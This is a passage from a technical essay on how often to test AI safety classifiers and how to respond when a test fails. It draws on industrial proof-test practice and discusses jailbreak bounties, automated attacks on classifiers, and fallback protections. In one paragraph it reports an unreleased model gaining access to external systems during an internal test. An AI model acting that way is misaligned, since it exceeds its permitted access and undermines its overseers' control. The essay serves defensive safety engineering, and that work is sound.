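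It is hard to say whether a safety classifier would decay faster or slower than the Stack Exchange classifier. It might decay more slowly, because requests for help with a nerve agent change much less from year to year than what forum users want to read. Forum interests change with every new software release, and some of the most viewed questions in the collection were about AI tools that were new at the time. But people try to fool safety classifiers, which nobody on Stack Exchange was doing, and that could make them decay faster. Anthropic's record without a public universal jailbreak doesn't settle the question, because the company changed its classifiers repeatedly during that period.

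An operator can measure the decay directly by keeping a frozen copy of an old classifier and scoring it each month on freshly labelled traffic. If the frozen copy loses recall at a steady d points a year, a classifier that the operator refreshes every τ years will have recall that averages dτ/2 points below that of a fresh one. At 12 points a year, decay lowers average recall by half a point with a monthly refresh, 1.5 points with a quarterly one and 6 points with a yearly one. Each measurement needs a few hundred harmful items, so this takes less work for an operator whose shadow tests already produce them.

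### Events that call for a test at once

Testing at fixed intervals suits failures that could begin on any day. Many classifier failures, however, begin when somebody changes something, and the operator can know that date in advance and schedule a test to follow the change. IEC 61511 already requires a full proof test after a change to the application logic.

Suppose two changes a year each cause the classifier to miss another 30% of harmful traffic, and a test with 90% coverage runs monthly. The gaps the test finds stay open for about two weeks on average, which adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 1/24, or 2.25 percentage points, to the average miss rate. Running the same test before each change goes live removes those 2.25 points, because the operator fixes the gaps before they affect users.

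| Event | Test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the classifier | Golden set, then a shadow test | Before the new version starts blocking |
| Update to the model whose internal numbers the classifier reads | Golden set at the live threshold, harmless items included | Before release |
| New product, route or type of account | End-to-end test | Before the first user |
| Change to a threshold or flag | End-to-end test on every route, and the golden set at the new setting | Before the change if possible, otherwise within minutes |
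| Silent change by a vendor | Golden set | As soon as the scores of fixed items move |
| Change to the written policy | Golden set with new labels | Before the policy takes effect |
| Report of a new jailbreak | Variations of the reported attack | The same day |

The operator isn't told when the vendor changes the hosted classifier. The simplest way to detect a change is to send the classifier the same hundred items every night and compare the scores with the previous night's. The items don't need to be a representative sample, because they are used only to show that the model has changed. Any shift beyond the usual rounding should trigger a run of the full golden set.

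In May 2025, Anthropic committed to having its Responsible Scaling Officer reconsider whether its safeguards were still sufficient before it released a new model, put an existing one on a new product surface, or offered a new form of access that makes safeguards harder to enforce, such as fine-tuning by customers. According to its February 2026 report, the company also generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significantly changed set of classifiers.

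Both commitments depend on someone recognising the event. Someone applying a rule about product surfaces could easily overlook Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, for example. The word "significantly" is also a weak point. Shire and Kim badly disrupted a probe with only 25 steps of fine-tuning, which few engineers would call a significant change. Building the test into the release software, so that no version or setting can go live without passing, is safer than asking people which changes are important.

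### What developers have promised

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at release. It does not specify how often. Planning the reassessment is one of its five steps, and in the last step the developer judges that plan together with the evidence from testing. A developer with excellent test results but no plan to repeat the tests would therefore have an incomplete case.

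Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it promised to reassess its whole argument that its safeguards are sufficient at least once a year. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

The 30 days match the response time in Clymer and colleagues' example, but a year plus 30 days is far more than three months. The yearly reassessment makes sense only as a full review, with other tests to find gaps between reviews. Anthropic did have other ways to find gaps, including its bug bounty and vendors who watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

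Anthropic has since shortened the cycle. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and these reports now generally contain what the 2025 safeguards report covered. The policy also requires a separate analysis whenever Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed the main procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked.

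Readers of these reports may still wait months to learn of a fault. Each report covers Anthropic's models and actions up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. According to The Next Web, the second report came out on August 14, 2026, and covered the period to July 15. If the next one takes the full six months, a fault that began on July 16 might not appear in a report until February 2027, seven months later. The reports are meant to inform the public and the company's leadership, so Anthropic's staff should find most faults much sooner.

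The February report also describes a routine test that runs more often. Anthropic sends identical sets of prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, on Google's cloud and on its own platform, and checks that all three block the same content. The report calls these batch tests "regular" without giving an interval. They test end to end, but only on the routes on the list. Even daily batches would have run more than 300 times during the eleven-month gap on the contractors' platforms without revealing it. Comparing platforms with each other also can't reveal a fault that lets the same content through on all three, so the operator has to compare each verdict with the expected one as well.

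Anthropic now tests less in one respect. In 2025 it planned to use stronger classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the live ones had missed, much like the reference in a shadow test. By February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". That may be sensible, since staff have to read whatever the stronger classifiers flag, but it also removes a test that could find kinds of misuse that neither bounty hunters nor prompt writers have thought of.

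OpenAI's published commitments are less specific about timing. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for severe risks, bars deployment of a model with High capability, the lower of two danger thresholds, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an "ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards" after that. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

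eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model gained access to external systems during an internal test. The incident forced a review, and in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, tightened its controls and began preparing another version of the framework. Although the fault was in a model's containment rather than in a content classifier, it illustrates why a schedule needs a rule for unplanned tests as well as planned ones.

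### What it costs to test too often

Sending one test item an hour down each of 50 routes adds 1,200 items a day, about 0.1% of the traffic of a service that handles a million a day. There is little reason to run end-to-end tests less often than that, except at night if nobody is available to act on an alarm.

Rerunning a golden set takes little effort, but extra runs soon stop providing new information because an unchanged classifier repeats its verdicts. A nightly run is useful for detecting a new threshold or a vendor's update, but it can't detect a new code word that isn't in the set. To find new content faster, the operator needs people to write and label new items to add to the set at a faster rate.

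Each run on fresh items can produce new false alarms. At an average of one per run, as in the earlier set with 20 categories, staff would investigate about 12 a year with monthly tests and 52 with weekly ones. After a while they may stop taking the alarms seriously. Clymer and colleagues raise a related concern that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

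Rushing the most labor-intensive tests makes them worse. Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models' capabilities every three months. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged finishing one round of evaluations three days late. It said the delay had let its teams do better work, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality evaluations. These evaluations measured model capabilities and didn't test classifiers, but red-teaming a classifier takes similarly skilled and patient work.

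The formula shows when such a trade pays. If a longer interval τ₂ replaces τ₁ and coverage rises from C₁ to C₂, the average time that a gap stays open is unchanged when

C₂/C₁ = (T − τ₁)/(T − τ₂)

With a full review every year, lengthening the routine test interval from three months to six is worthwhile only if coverage rises by more than half, for example from 50% to above 75%. With a full review every two years, a rise from 50% to just over 58% is enough, because gaps the routine test misses last much longer. Even a change that helps on average may break the rule for slow harm, since six months plus any repair time is well beyond a G of three months.

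Automation may make the choice easier. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced an automated system for attacking the company's own classifiers. Anthropic wanted a method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, and it counted this goal as met after a comparison with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. The bounty is a demanding standard, with more than 100 active hackers a month and payments of up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

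A system like this could attack every new version of a classifier before release and continue afterwards, without the delay of recruiting people. However, the comparison covered only biological-weapons classifiers, and an automated attacker may miss the same attacks as classifiers that the same company trained. It would still be worth paying bounty hunters to find attacks that the system misses.

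### A schedule for an example service

The following schedule uses invented figures for a service with a baseline miss rate of 5% and, for simplicity, only one path. Once every two years, the path loses its classifier, and the service misses the 95% of harmful traffic it would normally catch. Twice a year, somebody makes a change that would cause the classifier to miss another 30%. New kinds of content appear as in the earlier example.

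| Failure | Events a year | Extra share missed | Tests | Added misses, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost path | 0.5 | 95% | End-to-end test every day, with a one-day repair | 0.2 |
| Harmful change | 2 | 30% | Golden set and shadow test before release (C = 90%), and a full review every year | 3.0 |
| New content | 6 | 1% | Monthly test with fresh items (C = 50%), and a full review every year | 1.6 |

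A lost path stays open for an average of half a day before the test finds it, and for another day during the repair. This adds 0.5 × 0.95 × 1.5/365, or 0.2 points, to the average miss rate. The release test stops nine in ten harmful changes before they reach users. The rest stay in place for an average of six months until the full review, which adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3 points. Together with the 1.6 points from new content, the three failures raise the average miss rate from 5% to about 9.8%.

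On average, the harmful changes that slip past the release test therefore cause more misses than everything else in the table combined, although only one gets through every five years. Such changes add nothing in most years, but about 15 points in a year when one gets through.

| Change to the schedule | Total added misses, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| End-to-end test every hour | 4.8 |
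| Test for new content every fortnight | 4.8 |
| Monthly test that also finds half of the changes missed at release | 3.4 |
| Release test with 95% coverage | 3.3 |
| Full review every six months | 2.6 |

The first two changes save less than a tenth of a point each. The last one saves the most because it halves how long both harmful changes and new content wait for a full review. An operator who can't run a second full review can get more than half of that benefit by also using the monthly test to catch harmful changes that the release test missed. This works only if the monthly test differs from the release test, for instance by using recent traffic, because a faulty version that passed a test once will probably pass it again.

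These totals depend on guesses about how often things go wrong. If the operator knows only that two harmful changes occurred last year, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 a year, and the 3 points could be anywhere from 0.4 to 11. Raising the release test's coverage from 90% to 95% halves that part of the total at any of these rates.

The schedule also has to meet the requirement for slow harm. If the classifier guards against biological weapons and G is three months, the daily end-to-end test is easily frequent enough. The yearly review is not, because a change missed at release could stay in place for up to a year before anyone began to repair it. If repair takes a month, even a review every six months could leave the gap open for seven. The operator would need a full review more often than every two months, or a continuous search good enough to find such a gap in less than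 two months.

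## Responding to a failed test and revising the interval

A test schedule limits how long a fault can stay hidden, but the fault keeps doing harm until someone restores the protection. When a technician finds that a shutdown valve won't close, plant procedure is to record its condition, put other protection in place, repair the valve, test it again, and record its condition on return to service. Engineers later compare the failures found with the failure rate the designer assumed. A classifier's operator can follow the same sequence.

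### Recording the fault before repairing it

The *as-found* record describes equipment before anyone has cleaned, adjusted or restarted it, and the *as-left* record describes it afterwards. Green and Bell ask testers to keep both, and to note the test instrument used, any repair and retest, and whether the function would have worked in a real emergency. They want the as-found test even for a device the plant is about to scrap.

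A technician who greases a stiff valve before testing it destroys this evidence. The valve passes, and nobody learns that it would have stuck the day before. NRC's *Maintenance* (1998), a guide for inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls this *preconditioning*. At one plant, staff lubricated the stems of four containment spray valves before timing how fast they moved, and inspectors cited a violation. At another, a single hand switch moved two valves at once, and staff always timed valve A first, so valve B had already been moved before its own test. NRC accepts such preparation mainly where it protects people or equipment, as when operators lubricate a large diesel engine before starting it.

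A single unrecorded failure can change the test interval for a whole group of valves. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) gives the example of 35 valves tested yearly for three years. Its procedure lengthens the interval to 18 months if one valve fails in that time, and to 24 months if none does. A technician who frees one sticking valve before its test and doesn't record it could therefore leave all 35 untested for an extra six months.

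Restarting a failed classifier is the easiest way to destroy evidence of the fault, because a restart may clear a time-out or reload a setting. Before restarting it, the operator should save the exact version, the threshold and flags, the written policy and the score of every test item. If the classifier reads a language model's internal activations, the operator should also save that version of the model. An operator who rents a hosted classifier can't preserve the classifier itself, only its responses. The test program can save all this automatically whenever an item fails, so recording the fault doesn't delay the response to it.

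Classifier tests can also precondition each other. If a service stores recent verdicts to save computing power and blocks a test item on the website, the phone app may reuse the stored verdict and block the same item, even if the classifier there has crashed. Using a slightly different item on each route avoids this.

Green and Bell review passes as well as failures, looking for drift from one test to the next. An item that scores 0.98, 0.91 and 0.83 on three successive versions passes each time if the threshold is 0.6, but the operator will see the trend only if the records contain scores.

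### When a test is late

Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* counts a test as missed if it is more than 10% late. That allows about five weeks for a yearly test and three days for a monthly one. If the interval is τ₁ for a fraction X of the system's life and τ₂ for the rest, and the test is perfect, its formula reduces to

PFDavg = X·λτ₁/2 + (1 − X)·λτ₂/2

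The example valve has a λ of 0.01 per year. Skipping one yearly test in 15 years creates a single two-year interval, so X is 13/15 and the lifetime PFDavg rises only from 0.005 to 0.0057. But in the year after the skipped test, the valve's average probability of failure is 0.015, three times the usual figure, which puts it in SIL 1 instead of SIL 2.

For a classifier that guards against slow harm, the worst case matters more than the average. If tests are monthly, repair takes a month and the risk becomes unacceptable after three months, the operator normally has a month to spare, but skipping one test uses up that month. An operator who can't run a test on time can apply the same temporary protection as after a failed test.

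### Protection during the repair

According to Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*, the standard's second edition requires a plant to define the longest time a safety system may stay in bypass while the process runs, and to provide other measures to keep the process safe during that time. A classifier's operator has three main options.

| Fallback | Works when | Doesn't work when |
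|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold for blocking | The missed items scored just below it | They scored near zero, or the classifier never ran |
| Return to an older version | A recent release caused the fault | The content is new, or the old version can't read the current language model |
| Restrict access | The operator controls every affected route | Harmful traffic uses a route that nobody has listed |

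The as-found scores help with the choice. If the threshold is 0.6 and the missed items scored between 0.45 and 0.55, lowering the threshold to 0.45 will block them but cause more false alarms. If they scored 0.02, the service would have to block nearly everything to catch them.

In the formula for the average miss rate, r is the time until protection returns, which can be much shorter than the time until the final repair. In the example with six new kinds of harmful content a year, a two-week repair adds 0.23 percentage points to the average miss rate. A fallback that blocks the new content within a day cuts this to about 0.02 points. If a deadline covers only the repair, such as Anthropic's 30 days for corrective action, the operator still has to decide how to protect people in the meantime.

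### Estimating what got through

A classifier's operator can score past traffic again if the service has kept it, whereas a plant can't rerun past emergencies. Once a repaired classifier or a stronger reference is available, the operator runs it on everything the faulty version passed since the last successful test.

Suppose a monthly test fails at a service that handles a million items a day, and the repaired classifier flags 40,000 stored items that the faulty one had passed. People label a random sample of 1,000 and find 150 harmful, which implies about 6,000 harmful items among the 40,000. If the repaired classifier catches 80% of a separate set of similar items known to have been missed, the estimate of harmful items that got through rises to about 7,500. Sampling error in the 1,000 labels alone gives a range of about 6,400 to 8,600.

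Plotting the harmful items by day can also show when the gap opened. If the count jumps on the day of a settings change, that change is probably the cause. The daily count before the jump shows how many ordinary misses the repaired classifier picks up, and the operator should subtract these misses from the total.

The search can safely stop at the last passed test only if that test could have revealed this fault. If the failed item contains a code word that someone added to the test set this week, last month's pass is no evidence about that word, and the search has to go further back. The same applies when the test itself was faulty. Green and Bell say that when a calibration check shows an error in a test instrument, the plant should recheck the equipment tested with it, back to the last good test. An operator who discovers wrong labels in a golden set likewise has to discard the passes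 that relied on them.

The search can go back only as far as the service's logs do. Anthropic lists log retention, along with the ability to report cases to the police, among the measures that can support rapid remediation. Keeping more conversations also reduces users' privacy, so an operator might keep the full text only for as long as a gap could plausibly go undetected.

### Retraining and retesting

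Anthropic's 2025 retraining experiment cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days more. Anthropic's plan allowed one to ten days for ordinary adjustments to a classifier, and weeks to months for an attack that called for a new kind of defence. Training is therefore a small part of the repair time r, and an operator can speed up repairs more by preparing the release process in advance than by training faster.

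The same retraining created a new fault by raising false alarms on advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this by adding harmless biology questions to the training data. An engineer who reran only the attacks would have seen a twentyfold improvement and missed the rise in false alarms. Extra false alarms are safe failures at first, but they can lead to a dangerous failure if a team raises the threshold in response to complaints.

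A repair can also lower recall directly, as eight of the 79 successful repairs in Sandoval and Topcu did. The operator therefore has to rerun the whole golden set, including the harmless items and the categories that had no problems. If the failed items went into the training data, the golden set also needs new rewordings of those items.

The operator should remove the fallback threshold before the final run, because a pass with that lower threshold in place may show only that the lower threshold works. An end-to-end test on every route then checks that the repaired version is in service.

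The as-left record of versions, settings and scores becomes the baseline for the next test. The NRC notes that a pass after maintenance doesn't show that equipment works over a whole test interval. For the same reason, the operator shouldn't count a pass after a repair as a month without failures when estimating the failure rate λ.

### What the results show about the failure rate

One failure in twelve monthly tests suggests a rate of about one a year, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.03 to 5.6 a year. Green and Bell divide failures by operating time this way only when there are more than ten failures. Their example has 14 dangerous failures, but collecting them took 750 devices and ten years.

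A year without failures is also weak evidence of a low failure rate. After t years without a failure, a rate λ of up to 3/t a year remains plausible at 95% confidence, so one clean year is consistent with about three failures a year. The same rule gives a limit of 3/n on the miss rate after n test items without a miss. The limit of 3/t assumes that the test detects every failure. If the test covers only a fraction C of failures, it can reveal them only at the rate Cλ, and the limit on λ becomes 3/(Ct).

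| Coverage C | Highest plausible rate after one clean year | Clean years needed to put the rate below one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 a year | 3 |
| 50% | 6 a year | 6 |
| 20% | 15 a year | 15 |

At 20% coverage, twelve consecutive passes are compatible with fifteen failures a year, about twelve of which the test could not have detected. Those passes therefore justify lengthening the interval only very slightly, if at all.

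Under Hauge and Lundteigen's rule for plants, engineers may consider doubling the test interval only if the observed failure rate is less than half the assumed rate and its whole 90% confidence interval lies below the assumed rate. They must halve the test interval if the observed rate is more than double the assumed rate and its whole confidence interval lies above it. In one example, 800 smoke detectors were expected to have about 11 hidden failures in two years but had two, so engineers could consider doubling the test interval.

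An operator with one classifier would wait much longer for such evidence. At an assumed rate of one detectable failure a year, this rule would require about 2.3 years without a failure to double the interval, and four failures to halve it after one year. Waiting for four failures seems too slow for a safety classifier, since an extra test takes few resources and doesn't stop the service. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for lengthening the interval than for shortening it.

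When data are scarce, Hauge and Lundteigen combine them with the original estimate, which they treat as a stretch of earlier experience. If the operator assumed one failure a year and considers two a year a cautious figure, the assumption counts as one imaginary year with one failure. After x failures in t real years, the new estimate is

(1 + x)/(1 + t)

A first year with no failures lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.5, and a first year with three failures raises it to 2. The method limits how far a single lucky or unlucky year can move the estimate, but it also takes time to correct a poor first guess.

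Only relevant history should go into this calculation. Hauge and Lundteigen exclude the period before a redesign, and a classifier may get a new version every month. Tests that an old version passed are poor evidence about the next version, but a count of new code words can carry over because it describes the users.

Hauge and Lundteigen also recommend looking for the root cause when similar components fail for the same identifiable reason, instead of just testing them more often. Most classifier failures have such a cause. If a team raised the wrong threshold, a release check that rejects such changes will help more than finding the next mistake a week sooner.

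SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind these guidelines, updated them in 2021 and again in *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023). *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020) describes two ways to reassess the interval. Engineers can compare the observed failure rate with the rate assumed in design, or compare the resulting PFD with the maximum allowed. The second approach suits a classifier better because the operator can recalculate the average miss rate with new values for coverage, repair time and the share of traffic that falls in each gap.

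That share can change even if failures don't become more frequent. *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) describes a refinery that designed a heater's shutdown function for one demand every 30 years. After budget cuts, staff serviced a gas filter once a year instead of every quarter, and the heater tripped five times in five years. The function passed all its proof tests, but Grone calculates that the plant now needed SIL 3 instead of SIL 1. The equivalent for a classifier would be a gap that accounted for 1% of harmful traffic last year and accounts for 20% now that a forum has publicized it.

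### When an incident gets past the test

If a user reports a gap that last week's test should have revealed, the operator learns about the test as well as the classifier. Mostia, in Control Global, advises plants to treat unusual dangerous failures as near misses and find their root causes when judging coverage. The operator first needs to establish whether the gap existed when the test ran. If it did, the incident is evidence for a lower C.

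The golden set in the earlier example detected 16 of 20 planted faults, or 80%. Adding one missed real incident lowers the coverage estimate to 16 of 21, or 76%, and adding three lowers it to 16 of 23, or 70%. Even 70% is probably too high, given the bias in planted faults. If coverage for real failures were 80%, three misses in a row would have a 1 in 125 chance.

Adding the incident to the golden set helps catch a repeat, but it isn't a reason to restore the old estimate of C, because the set will still have no item for the next unfamiliar failure.

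A lower C also shortens the longest interval that meets the target. In the earlier example, with a target miss rate of 7%, a yearly full review and no repair time, the routine test must run at least every seven months at 80% coverage, every four months at 50%, and every two months at 40%. At one third, no interval is short enough, because the gaps that only the full review can find account for the full 7%. A full review every six months would meet the target even without a routine test.
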